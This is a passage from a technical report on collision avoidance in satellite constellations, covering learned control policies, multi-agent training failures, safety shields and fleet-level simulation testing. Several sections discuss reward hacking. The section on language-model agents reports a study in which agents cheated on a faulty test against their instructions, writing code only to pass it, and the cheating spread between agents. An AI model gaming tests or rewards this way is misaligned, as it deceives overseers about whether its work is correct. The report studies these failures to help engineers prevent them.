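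The number of disabled satellites strongly affects the collision rate because a working satellite can still avoid a disabled one. Two satellites collide only if neither can dodge, so the rate of collisions between satellites grows with the square of the share disabled. A fault that reaches half of all satellites causes about a quarter as many of these collisions as one that reaches them all, and a fault that reaches a tenth causes about a hundredth. Collisions with debris grow only in proportion to the share disabled, because they depend only on whether the satellite can dodge. Giving groups of satellites different parts, software or data therefore reduces the danger of collision by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of satellites disabled, provided that the working satellites know where the disabled ones are.

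The clock also gives a time limit for recovery. If all manoeuvring stopped, the chance of a possible collision would reach 1% after about 36 minutes at the value for May 2026, or after about two and a half hours with the smaller distance. Both limits are somewhat strict, because satellites will already have manoeuvred to avoid most of the conjunctions due in the first few hours. These manoeuvres stop protecting them after a day or two, which is about as long as a storm like that of May 2024 lasts.

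## What changes when the decision rules are learned

If every satellite in a fleet runs the same program, one flaw in it can disable them all. Engineers can read a hand-written program to look for the flaw. A learned policy consists of thousands or millions of numbers set by training, and reading them reveals little about what the satellite will do. Training can also produce behavior that works in the simulator but fails when a satellite encounters others in orbit.

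### What has flown

On 30 October 2025 a neural network turned a small satellite called InnoCube to a commanded orientation and held it there. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based controller of this kind. The error fell below 1 degree on every axis within 114 seconds. In December the final version of the network made seven turns in a row, each taking 44 to 96 seconds.

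The network had trained only in simulation, and the real satellite differed from the simulated one. For example, its reaction wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting. The network worked despite this, which suggests that a learned policy can tolerate some errors in its simulator. But it controlled only which way the satellite faced, and no other satellite's behaviour affected the result.

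A second satellite ran a learned policy without being controlled by it. In *Toward Trusted Onboard AI*, Whitney and Melville (2025) trained a network to choose between drifting, charging the battery and slowing the reaction wheels. They then ran a copy on LIME, a satellite of similar size, where it received data about the satellite but could not send commands. According to their review of earlier work, learned policies for choosing a satellite's tasks, including what to photograph, had been validated only in simulation.

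NASA's Starling swarm makes more of its own decisions, but apparently by methods that engineers specified. NASA says that in a test from August 2023 to May 2024, the satellites looked for interesting features in the upper atmosphere, exchanged what they found and replanned their observations. Tech Briefs describes the software as automated reasoning and distributed planning. Miller reports in *Starling Swarm Flight Results* that the swarm planned its burns with commercial formation-flying software. Whitney and Melville note that Starling's camera-based navigation used classical estimation and tracking, with no machine learning. NASA tested an updated version of the swarm's decision software in summer 2025.

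No public source shows that a large fleet uses a learned policy to avoid collisions. Starlink's published rules are explicit. In *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance*, Kuhl, Wang and colleagues (2025) credit rule-based strategies with allowing constellations to grow efficiently. Kim and colleagues point out that some operators use proprietary autonomous systems. One of these systems could contain a learned component without outsiders knowing. The evidence about learned avoidance therefore comes from simulations and theory rather than accidents.

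### How a satellite learns a policy

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. InnoCube's network went through the following cycle once per simulated second:

1. **Observation.** The network received 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rate of turn and the wheel speeds. Most came from both the current second and the one before, so that the network could tell how they were changing.
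2. **Action.** It produced three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torque on the three wheels.
3. **Simulation.** A model of the satellite calculated the result.
4. **Reward.** A formula gave a high score for facing the target, a lower one for getting closer and a negative one for turning away.
5. **Update.** After a batch of steps, the training algorithm adjusted the network to make actions more likely if they had led to higher scores than expected.

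The algorithm was a form of proximal policy optimization, which keeps one lucky batch of data from changing the policy too much. Changing an action's probability by more than 20% in one update brought no further gain in the training objective. The final stage of training took a billion steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight. To prepare the network for unexpected conditions, Djebko and colleagues varied the simulated satellite from trial to trial, for instance by changing its resistance to turning by up to 15%.

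Designers specify the reward but not the behaviour that earns it, so a policy may score well in a way they did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. When Djebko and colleagues added a penalty for turning too fast, they also penalised abrupt changes of torque, because the network might otherwise have learned to switch the wheels back and forth between extremes.

They also have to decide how much a distant reward counts. Training maximises the sum

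γ^*t*₁ × *r*₁ + γ^*t*₂ × *r*₂ + …,

where *r*₁ is a reward received after time *t*₁, and so on, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. InnoCube's wheel controller used a γ of 0.95 per one-second step, so a reward a minute away counted for less than 5% of an immediate one. That is reasonable for a turn lasting two minutes. If a policy decided every ten minutes whether to dodge and used the same γ per decision, a collision 12 hours ahead would count for only 2.5% of its full cost. The policy might then accept the collision to save propellant. With a γ of 0.999, the collision would count for 93%.

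#### Learning together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several satellites act in the same simulation. This makes learning harder because each satellite's partners may change their behaviour while it learns, so an action that worked earlier may later fail even though the satellite has made no mistake.

A common solution is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, a computer on the ground uses the observations and rewards of all satellites to improve the policy. In flight, each satellite needs only its own observations, including any messages it receives.

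Stephenson and Schaub use this approach in their wildfire simulation. Each satellite observes its own motion, its free storage, its next ground contact and the next 32 known fires. It can photograph one of these fires or send data to the ground. Stephenson and Schaub train a single policy on the experience of all satellites, and each satellite runs a copy. Because there is only one policy, several policies cannot keep adapting to each other in a feedback loop.

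### What simulated constellations have achieved

Stephenson and Schaub first trained their policy on one satellite, then continued training it in constellations. They studied layouts of 4, 12 and 48 satellites and found that the joint training could improve on the original policy where satellites interacted more.

Joint training is not always necessary. The four satellites in the study by Stephenson and colleagues came close to the best joint schedule, though each ran a policy that had trained alone. Training took about a day on a 32-core computer and covered 10 to 15 years of simulated flight. The satellites announced their next targets, so they did not have to learn conventions for dividing the work. Their cooperation is easier to check because an engineer can read the announcement rule.

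*Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Satellite Assignment Problems* (2024) simulates a much larger constellation, with 324 satellites in 18 planes serving 450 places on the ground. Each satellite observes only the tasks and satellites near it, to keep the problem manageable. A satellite that chooses a task out of reach gets no benefit for that step and charges its battery instead.

Learned collision avoidance among several satellites has received less attention. *SpaceMARL*, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained a policy for ground vehicles and transferred it to satellites. The transferred policy did better than one trained directly in the orbital simulation, and it still worked well when the simulation included the effect of the Earth's flattened shape on orbits. Training in a more realistic simulator does not necessarily produce a better policy.

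According to Kim and colleagues, most other work on avoidance considers a single spacecraft or operator. One example, cited in *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance*, is a 2023 study by Bourriez and colleagues that trained an agent to decide on avoidance manoeuvres from incomplete information without human help. Such work can show that a satellite avoids debris, but not that two satellites with the same policy avoid each other.

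Good results in photography are also weak evidence of safe collision avoidance. A constellation that takes 90% of the possible pictures is doing well, but an avoidance policy that succeeds in 99.9% of conjunctions still fails in 1 of 1,000. Starlink's present rules missed their risk target in about 1 of 9,400. To show with 95% confidence that a learned policy fails no more often than that, a tester would need about 28,000 simulated conjunctions without a failure, in traffic that resembles real traffic.

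### How training can lead to joint failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures among AI systems by the systems' goals. Miscoordination occurs when systems with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together, as when two satellites of one fleet both delay. Conflict occurs when systems with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for instance between competitors in a market, and matters little for collision avoidance.

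Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (groups acquiring abilities or goals that no member has) and security. They focus mainly on AI agents far more capable than a network that selects burns, but note that many of the risks also apply to simpler systems. At least six mechanisms could affect satellites.

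#### A shared reward hides one satellite's loss

Four satellites share a ground station and jointly earn one point for each image they send down. Under one policy, each sends 25 images per orbit, for a total of 100. Under another, three satellites send 35 each and the fourth never gets antenna time, for a total of 105. Training favours the second policy because the reward depends only on the total.

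A different reward can prevent this. If the designers add up the square roots of the satellites' scores, the equal policy earns 4 × √25 = 20 and the unequal one 3 × √35 ≈ 17.7. This reward discourages starvation but does not rule it out, since a large enough gain for the other three satellites would still outweigh the fourth's loss.

A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which satellite's action helped, which Hammond and colleagues discuss as the credit assignment problem. If chance affects each satellite's score independently and to the same extent, the variance of the total grows in proportion to the number of satellites. Detecting the same improvement in one satellite's behaviour therefore takes about 100 times as many trials with 100 satellites as with one. Rare but important actions, such as dodging a collision, are the hardest to learn from a shared reward.

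#### Conventions that only training partners share

Where two planes of a shell cross, one satellite is heading north and the other south. A fleet could learn to avoid collisions by having the northbound satellite arrive slightly late and the southbound one slightly early. The opposite convention works equally well, so chance events early in training may determine which one a fleet learns.

Two fleets that learn opposite conventions have the same problem as fleets with opposite right-of-way rules. When their satellites meet, both arrive late or both arrive early, and they are still on course to collide. If each fleet learns one of the two conventions at random, two fleets disagree half the time, and four fleets all agree only one time in eight.

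Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure with language models in simulated road traffic. They trained one model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, a convention they attribute to India. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment was small, but the cause was again that the two conventions were incompatible, although each worked on its own.

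#### More satellites than in training

Stephenson and Schaub designed their policy to run in constellations of any size, but this does not ensure that its decisions remain good at every size. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to do well on inputs between their training examples and to fail beyond them.

One reason is that a network usually has a fixed number of inputs. Suppose an avoidance policy observes only the ten nearest objects. In training, a satellite has to consider four objects on average, and if their number varies at random, it exceeds ten only 0.3% of the time. If traffic triples, the average rises to 12 and the number exceeds ten 65% of the time. In those cases, the policy checks the satellite's new path against only some of the relevant objects.

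An unstable chain of manoeuvres can also go unnoticed in a small training fleet. Under the unstable policy in the earlier example, a disturbance grows less than twofold by the time it reaches the fourth satellite in a row. Training with four satellites would therefore hardly penalise the behaviour that causes trouble in a full shell.

#### One blind spot in every copy

In *Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Earth-Observing Satellite Constellation Operations*, Herrmann, Stephenson and Schaub copy a single policy to every satellite to avoid the extra computation of joint training. Sharing a policy also gives every satellite the same weaknesses, so their failures can be correlated. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among the network effects.

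If the simulated traffic contained only objects on nearly circular orbits, for example, no copy would have encountered an object like RBSP A, the retired probe with an elongated orbit, in training. Each satellite that met one might misjudge it in the same way. Testing more copies would not reveal the problem unless the test included such an object.

Training several networks from different random starting points would help less than it seems, because networks that share a simulator would not fail independently, just as separately written programs do not. InnoCube's simulator did not include the delay of up to 20 seconds in the reaction wheels, so every network trained in it would have first encountered the delay in orbit.

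#### Old and new versions in the same shell

Retraining a policy to correct one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere, including its convention for crossings. An operator also cannot usually update thousands of satellites at the same moment, so two versions fly together for a while. If a share *p* of the satellites has the new version and encounters between versions are as likely as others, the share of encounters within the fleet that involve both is

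2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Satellites with the new version | Old meets old | Old meets new | New meets new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

If the two versions have opposite conventions, every encounter in the middle column is dangerous, even though each version is safe when every satellite runs it. During an update at a steady pace, an average of one third of encounters within the fleet are mixed. A small trial also reveals little about the final state. With 1% of the satellites updated (first row), only one encounter in 10,000 is between two updated satellites, so almost the whole trial tests whether the new version is compatible with the old.

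*On-Orbit Space AI* (2026), a survey of AI methods for constellations, recommends clearly separating the parts of a system that may adapt from those that must stay stable and certifiable. A rule for which satellite passes first belongs in the stable part. Training could then improve how efficiently a satellite follows the rule without changing the rule.

#### Learning to leave the burn to others

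Waiting to decide on an avoidance manoeuvre can be sensible, because tracking improves as an encounter approaches and many encounters turn out to be harmless, but a later burn has to be larger. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) uses data on past avoidance manoeuvres to train a policy that weighs these two effects. The policy aims to save propellant by deciding early, and in both real and artificial encounters it provided at least as strong a guarantee against collision as the alternative.

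Whether a policy learns to burn early or wait can depend on whether the other object can also dodge. Suppose a burn 24 hours before closest approach uses one unit of propellant, a burn 12 hours before uses two, and better tracking in between shows that no burn is needed in 20% of cases. Against debris, waiting uses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units on average, so the policy learns to burn early. If the other object is a satellite that moves in half of the remaining cases, waiting uses only 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8 units on average. The policy then learns to wait, although its reward has no term for leaving the maneuver to the other satellite.

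The effect is strongest when the other operator reliably gives way. SpaceX moves its satellite if another operator does not respond, so a policy trained against simulated Starlink satellites could learn that it never needs to move. If two satellites with such policies approach each other, neither moves. Even if they agree at the last moment to take turns, each spends 0.8 units per conjunction on average, compared with 0.5 if they had taken turns burning early. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this is a conflict, because both would have been better off with another outcome.

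Selection can produce the same result without such training, because an operator that compares policies by their propellant use will tend to choose the one that waits. The operator could instead count both satellites' propellant in the comparison and in the reward. In the example, the total for waiting would then be between 1.2 and 1.6 units, depending on when the other satellite burned, and the policy would again learn to act early. A policy that controlled when to submit trajectories could also learn to exploit a first-come-first-served register by submitting rarely.

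### Cheating among language-model agents

There is direct evidence that AI agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other, but it comes from agents that write software. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on language models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could report the fault or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

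Agents based on one of the models cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of their teammates' cheats.

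Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins.

These percentages do not apply to satellites, because a small neural network that selects burns does not read its neighbours' code or look for approval in a shared record. The results would matter more for an operator that used teams of language-model agents to write flight software or plan manoeuvres on the ground. The agents' underlying models never changed, only the information they received about others, and that point does carry over to satellites. A satellite's learned policy may also receive messages from its neighbours, so testing it alone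 does not establish how it will behave in a fleet.

### Shields

A shield is a filter, separate from the policy, that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. It can prevent some of these failures even if the policy itself is not trustworthy, and it is simple enough for engineers to check.

To build a shield, engineers need a set *W* of collision-free states. From every state in *W*, the satellite must have at least one action that keeps it in *W*, whatever its surroundings do. Engineers can find *W* by starting with all collision-free states and repeatedly removing those from which no action is certain to keep the satellite in the remaining set, until there are no more to remove. The shield then allows an action only if every state that could follow is in *W*. If the model of the surroundings is correct, a satellite that starts in *W* stays safe however bad its learned policy is.

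InnoCube flew with a simpler protection, which Djebko and colleagues call a Safety Cage. It limited the speed of the reaction wheels, and a separate program checked for anomalies. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second, for instance, the program switched off the network and left the satellite idle. Idling was safe because the solar panels on all of InnoCube's long sides generate enough power even while it tumbles.

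A policy can learn to work within such limits. Whitney and Melville cite a simulation by Bajenaru and colleagues in which a safety system intervened at a rate of 6.85% with a rule-based policy and never with a learned one. The learned policy also photographed slightly more targets (34.09 compared with 33.77).

#### Why separate shields can fail together

Doing nothing is not a safe fallback for a satellite on a collision course. In the earlier example of two satellites crossing at right angles, a separate shield would block both of a satellite's options, and adding a third option does not help. The table shows the miss distance when each satellite can arrive 0.2 seconds early, on time or 0.2 seconds late.

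| | B early | B on time | B late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A early** | 0 km | 1.1 km | 2.1 km |
| **A on time** | 1.1 km | 0 km | 1.1 km |
| **A late** | 2.1 km | 1.1 km | 0 km |

Six of the nine combinations are safe, but every row and every column contains a zero, so two separate shields would each reject all three actions. If both then used the same fallback, such as staying on time, the satellites would collide.

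Shields that do prevent collisions can still leave satellites deadlocked. For example, a climbing satellite and a descending one may each have reserved the altitude band it occupies. Each shield stops its satellite from entering a band that another has reserved, and from giving up its own band before the next one is free. If each satellite needs the other's band, both wait forever. They never break a safety rule, but neither reaches its destination, and the lower one uses propellant to hold its altitude against drag. Better training cannot end the deadlock, because the shields reject the only useful action.

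#### Joint shields and their limits

A joint shield evaluates actions in combination. At the crossing, it could allow A to arrive early or on time and require B to arrive late. Every remaining combination is safe, so each satellite can check its own list of allowed actions without waiting for another message. The compatible promises of Adalat and colleagues work the same way.

Such a shield also helps when satellites run different versions of the policy. The proof remains valid if the old and new policies both stay within the same lists, so the operator does not need to repeat it after each round of training. But the lists have to assign different duties, so someone must still decide which satellite gets less freedom. The lists also have to change if B can no longer arrive late, perhaps because debris is in the way.

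With three choices per satellite, ten satellites have 59,049 possible combinations of choices, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. In some traffic, no combination is safe. For example, if four satellites are on course to collide with one another, each needs a different arrival time, and three choices are not enough. The designers then have to allow more burn sizes or keep the traffic from reaching such a state.

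Planning jointly for even two satellites is difficult. Kim and colleagues, who compute joint policies by search rather than learning, found that a grid covering the satellites' full relative position and velocity would make the problem too large, so they used only the expected separation along the track, the velocity changes each satellite has already made and the time remaining. Their policies performed nearly as well as central control with 28.5% fewer exchanges of information. But they assumed that shared information reaches both satellites at once. A joint shield has the same weakness, because if one satellite has switched to a new pair of lists and the other has not, the shield may allow both to arrive late.

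Two operators would also have to agree on the lists, keep them up to date and accept each other's evidence that the satellites obey them. No shield can make up for late or wrong predictions, which caused most of Starlink's missed risk targets.

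## Testing the constellation as a whole

Imperfect information is a leading cause of failure, so a test of the constellation has to include it. The test also needs enough satellites for their manoeuvres to affect one another. Testing this in orbit would endanger the fleet, so most of it has to be done in simulation.

### Limits that a constellation can fail

A test can disprove the claim that manoeuvre cascades die out only if the claim specifies a numerical limit, a period and a set of conditions. For example, the claim could be that the average amplification factor stays below 0.25 over a year of planned traffic. The other claims that a constellation's safety case must support need limits of the same kind.

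A safety limit also needs to be paired with a minimum level of service. *Satellite Navigation and Coordination with Limited Information Sharing* (2022), which trains simulated satellites to reach goals without colliding, recommends considering the collision rate and the success rate together. Otherwise, a policy could score well on collisions because its satellites make no progress toward their goals.

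Regulators seldom set limits for a whole constellation. Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, observes that they focus on the risk from a single satellite, and treat its risk of hitting a large object as zero while it can manoeuvre. He proposes a pass-or-fail test for the whole constellation, based on how many satellites an operator can maintain at a given altitude before fragments from their break-ups start to accumulate, even in an initially empty orbit.

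Nine of the 16 constellations he assessed exceeded their critical size under plausible assumptions. Eutelsat Next exceeded its critical size with 528 satellites, while a planned Starlink mobile service with 15,000 did not, so the number of satellites alone did not determine the result. Changing one assumption can reverse a result, as with OneWeb and Eutelsat Next, which together exceed the threshold for unlimited debris growth if their satellites last five years but not if they last eight. The test concerns long-term debris, so a constellation could pass it and still have long manoeuvre cascades.

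### A simulation in which satellites react to one another

The simulator has to keep each satellite's true position separate from what the various operators believe it to be. Satellites decide from the believed positions, and the true ones determine whether they collide. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The simulator moves every object along its true path, with random errors in drag and thrust.
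2. It delivers the messages that are due. Some arrive late, some state too small a covariance, and some never arrive.
3. Every satellite, including those of other operators, runs its own decision rules on the data it has received.
4. Burns change the true paths immediately, but other satellites learn of them only through later messages.
5. The simulator records which earlier burn, if any, created each new conjunction, so that engineers can count follow-on manoeuvres.

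Engineers can model the delays as Kim and colleagues did, by calculating when each satellite would pass over its ground stations. In their model, two operators can update each other only after both satellites have contacted the ground. A fleet test should add the time for download, screening and upload, which their model leaves out.

The simulator must also be able to make many satellites miss the same update. If each of 1,000 satellites independently misses 1% of its updates, about ten miss any given update, and the chance that 40 or more miss it is less than one in a billion. An outage at the source affects all 1,000, and a simulator with only independent losses would practically never produce such an event.

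#### What existing simulators leave out

VESTA, the Georgia Tech simulator used in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, resembles this design in one respect, because each avoidance manoeuvre changes the satellite's later encounters. It simulated 5,824 working satellites for a year. When none of them manoeuvred, it counted 11,811 conjunctions with a collision probability above 1 in 100,000. Under each of five right-of-way rules, it counted between 9,393 and 10,175. The domino effect parameter was therefore between −0.20 and −0.14, which means that avoidance removed more conjunctions than it created.

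The study offers two reasons: satellites that maneuvered chose paths without secondary conjunctions, and satellites that never moved had repeated conjunctions with the same objects. Other operators' satellites did react in VESTA, but they had perfect knowledge and always followed the common rule. The simulation contained no debris, and the analysis excluded conjunctions within the five largest constellations, where Chen and colleagues looked for cascades.

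*Simulation of satellites and constellations for the assessment of collision avoidance operations* (Burgis, Rohrmüller and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster program that simulates more than a year in less than 24 hours of computing. It saves time partly by representing each orbital plane with one satellite and restoring the ideal spacing between planes at every step. As a result, no simulated satellite can leave its slot and disturb its neighbours. An optional filter discards all conjunctions within a constellation. A follow-up project, TU Darmstadt's *CASCADE*, lets operators search for rules that would divide collision-avoidance work between two fleets in a chosen proportion.

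Long-term debris models simplify further. In *Self-Induced Collision Risk Analysis for Large Constellations*, Lewis, Radtke and colleagues simulated a constellation of 1,080 satellites and assumed that active ones avoid every collision. Their program found about 578,000 close approaches in a year with ten-second steps, and 13 with the usual five-day steps. The estimated collision rate was still within about 15%, because the method scales up from its samples. But a cascade that lasts a few hours would fall entirely between two samples.

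Simulators built for training are more flexible. *OrbitZoo* (Oliveira, Dyreby and colleagues, 2025) presents one in which several satellites can learn to avoid collisions, and reports an average error of 0.16% against Starlink data. That figure supports the simulator's orbital mechanics but not its assumptions about how other operators make decisions. For tests of waiting times, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025) lists Stephenson and Schaub's open-source package for assigning tasks to satellites. An assessor would need to check that the package limits how many satellites a ground station can serve at once.

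None of these programs has demonstrated a test in which thousands of satellites follow several operators' actual rules while receiving faulty data. An operator that wants such a test will have to build much of it, and will need its neighbours' decision rules or at least a good imitation of them.

### Changing the fleet, breaking it and searching for the worst case

Engineers should first vary the number of satellites, because a disturbance that grows slightly from one satellite to the next looks harmless in a short row. They should vary traffic density separately. *Satellite Navigation and Coordination with Limited Information Sharing* tests policies with a different number of satellites than they were trained with, but every scenario contains three pieces of debris. Finally, engineers should mix software versions, especially in equal shares, because encounters between versions are then most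 frequent.

The next step is to give many satellites the same fault at the same moment. Engineers can stop all conjunction messages, feed every satellite the same wrong drag forecast, or make every copy of the software mishandle one type of object. They can also simulate surges in close approaches based on past events. After the destruction of Cosmos 1408, according to Rao, monitoring services predicted surges of up to thousands of new close approaches a day, recurring about every six months. A fleet might cope with such a surge or with an outage of the message service, yet fail if both happen in the same week.

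Random tests rarely find failures that need precise timing. In the crossing example, two delayed satellites collide only if they arrive within about 2 milliseconds of each other. If the test picks the difference in arrival times at random between −5 and 5 seconds, about one run in 2,500 ends in a collision. A search program can use the miss distance as a score and keep making changes that reduce it. If each change halves the remaining time difference, the program gets from 5 seconds to under 2 milliseconds in 12 runs. It can search for the longest cascade or the longest wait in the same way.

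A search that finds a failure proves that the failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. The search can also miss failures, because the program may get stuck on a scenario that only looks like the worst, so finding none proves little.

### Shadow mode

Once the software passes in simulation, it can run in shadow mode, where it receives real data and records its decisions while the existing software stays in control. Whitney and Melville's experiment on the satellite LIME worked this way. Shadow mode exposes the software to errors that nobody thought to simulate, such as ephemerides that predict a path into the ground.

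Running new software alongside the old and recording its decisions without carrying them out cannot reveal a cascade. If the new software would have dodged and the old software did not, the neighbours continue to respond to a satellite that stayed where it was. Engineers can partly fill this gap by feeding the whole fleet's recorded decisions into a simulator and letting simulated neighbours respond to them. Only real burns, like the one NASA's Starling swarm made for a Starlink satellite, test the complete loop from decision to burn to the neighbours' responses. Tests in a shell that is still filling up are also limited, because traffic there is thinner than the software will eventually face.

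### What a clean result proves

Suppose that each simulated year of the fleet ends in a collision with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* years all pass without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show a rate below one collision in 1,000 fleet-years, engineers need about 3,000 fleet-years without a collision. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, a test of that length would still have no collisions 5% of the time. Engineers can also allow for a few collisions if they make the test longer and fix its length in advance.

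| Collisions seen | 95% upper bound | Fleet-years needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7,800 |

Repairing the software after a failure restarts the count, and the new runs need new scenarios. Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence. If a team submits 14 versions that all have a true failure rate of one in 1,000, there is a 51% chance that at least one passes.

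The runs must also be independent. A thousand runs with the same solar storm thoroughly test the constellation's response to that storm, but not to others. If storms cause most of the risk, *n* is closer to the number of different storms than to the number of runs.

The computing is demanding but feasible. Lewis and colleagues needed several months on an eight-core computer to simulate 20 fleet-years in ten-second steps. If "several" means three, 3,000 fleet-years would take that computer about 37 years, or 2,000 cores about two months. For a shell of 1,000 satellites, the test would cover 26 billion satellite-hours. That scale has some precedent, since MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page about a system that prevents aircraft collisions, mentions billions of virtual flight hours in the system's testing.

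Engineers can get more information from each run by adding up collision probabilities as well as counting collisions. After each encounter, the simulator calculates the chance that the two objects would have hit each other, given the errors it has applied. The sum of these probabilities over a year estimates the expected number of collisions. The calculation must use the true distribution of errors, because using the covariances that operators publish would carry the mistakes in those covariances into the estimate.

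### Making rare failures common enough to study

Importance sampling makes a rare cause more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for this in the result. Suppose a long outage of conjunction messages occurs once in 1,000 fleet-years, and one outage in 100 leads to a collision. This cause then produces one collision per 100,000 fleet-years, so ordinary simulation would need to cover about 10 million fleet-years to produce 100 such collisions.

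The engineers can instead put an outage into half of all runs. Each collision in those runs then counts for only 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision. In 20,000 runs they would see about 100, and the estimate would be

100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 1 in 100,000,

with 500 times less computing. A collision in a run without an outage, by contrast, counts for 0.999/0.5, or nearly 2. One such collision would raise the estimate elevenfold. The method therefore works well for the cause that the engineers chose and slightly worsens the estimate for all others.

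Splitting suits failures that build up gradually, such as cascades. Engineers define a series of levels, for instance 5, 10, 20 and 40 follow-on manoeuvres. Whenever a run reaches a level, the simulator copies it several times and continues each copy with different random events. Multiplying together the shares of runs that get from each level to the next gives the probability of reaching the last one.

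If one run in ten advances at each of four levels, the final probability is one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per level, splitting estimates this probability with a typical error of about 19%. Ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 complete runs for the same precision. Splitting does not help if chance plays no part after the start. For example, if a date error disables every satellite at midnight, all the copies end the same way.

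#### When the model is wrong

Both methods estimate how often a failure occurs in the model, so neither can find a failure that the model excludes. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator omits a mechanism that causes one collision every 100 fleet-years. This possibility adds 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 collisions per fleet-year, to the expected rate, and even a million clean runs of the simulator would not reduce that amount.

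*Averting 'Gravity'* gives an example of how much one convenient assumption can hide. Debris models usually give avoidance a fixed success rate, and some simulations for the European Space Agency put it at 100% for constellations. In the paper's own model, the failure rate rises with the number of fragments *q*, because satellites can handle only so many warnings:

α(*q*) = α₀ + (1 − α₀) × *q*/(*q* + *Q*).

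Here α₀ is the failure rate with no fragments, and *Q* measures the capacity for avoidance. With α₀ at 5%, the failure rate is 14% when *q* is a tenth of *Q*, and 53% when they are equal. Because the failure rate rises with debris, the orbital shell has two stable states at some launch rates, one with little debris and one with a lot. In one example, 99% of satellites complete their missions just below the tipping point of 2.51 launches per unit of time, but only 17% do at a rate of 4. The model is deliberately simple, so these numbers don't describe a real shell. But a simulator that fixed the failure rate at 5% would never show the jump between the two states.

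Engineers can look for such errors by simulating past events with known outcomes. If a simulator predicts that fragments of Cosmos 1408 cause many more encounters with other objects, but Rao found a decrease, engineers need to correct the simulator or at least explain the difference. VESTA's developers had to include station-keeping to match the historical record of conjunctions more closely.

A test can get the total number of conjunctions right and still misjudge the collision risk. Burgis and colleagues compared two conjunction-detection methods whose average counts differed by less than 2%. One of them reported far too many very close approaches because it used the distance between the orbits instead of the distance between the satellites.

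### What proof can add

A proof can cover every fleet that meets its assumptions, including fleets of sizes that nobody has simulated. But no general method exists for finding such proofs. Apt and Kozen (1986) showed in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that checking whether a property holds for every number of components is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it correctly in all cases.

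No algorithm can always determine whether a family of systems works correctly at every size, because such a family can imitate an arbitrary computer program. Suppose the system with *n* components runs the program for *n* steps and raises an alarm if the program stops. Each system is finite, so a computer can check it. But the alarm stays silent at every size only if the program never stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always determine whether a program stops.

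Proofs about particular designs are still possible. The problem is also decidable in principle for a fleet of fixed size, although 1,000 satellites with only ten states each have 10^1000 joint states. For some designs, checking a small system is enough to cover systems of every size. One example is a ring of identical components that pass around a single token. Only the holder may act, and the token carries no other information. For many properties that involve two components, a ring of four or five behaves like any larger one. Satellites that passed around a single permission to manoeuvre could fit this pattern, but in a large fleet they would have to wait too long for their turn.

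If each satellite stays inside its own altitude band whatever the others do, proving that no two bands ever overlap rules out collisions among any number of satellites, because a collision needs only two. This argument fails if a satellite's path depends on its neighbours, because proofs that satellite A can avoid B and that it can avoid C don't show that it can avoid both at once. For chains, Chen and colleagues derived a stability condition that holds for a ring of any size, but only if the satellites behave as the model assumes.

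#### The proof for aircraft

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for aircraft, shows what such a proof requires. It tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed to keep other aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Its advice comes from a table that divides possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, far too many to verify directly.

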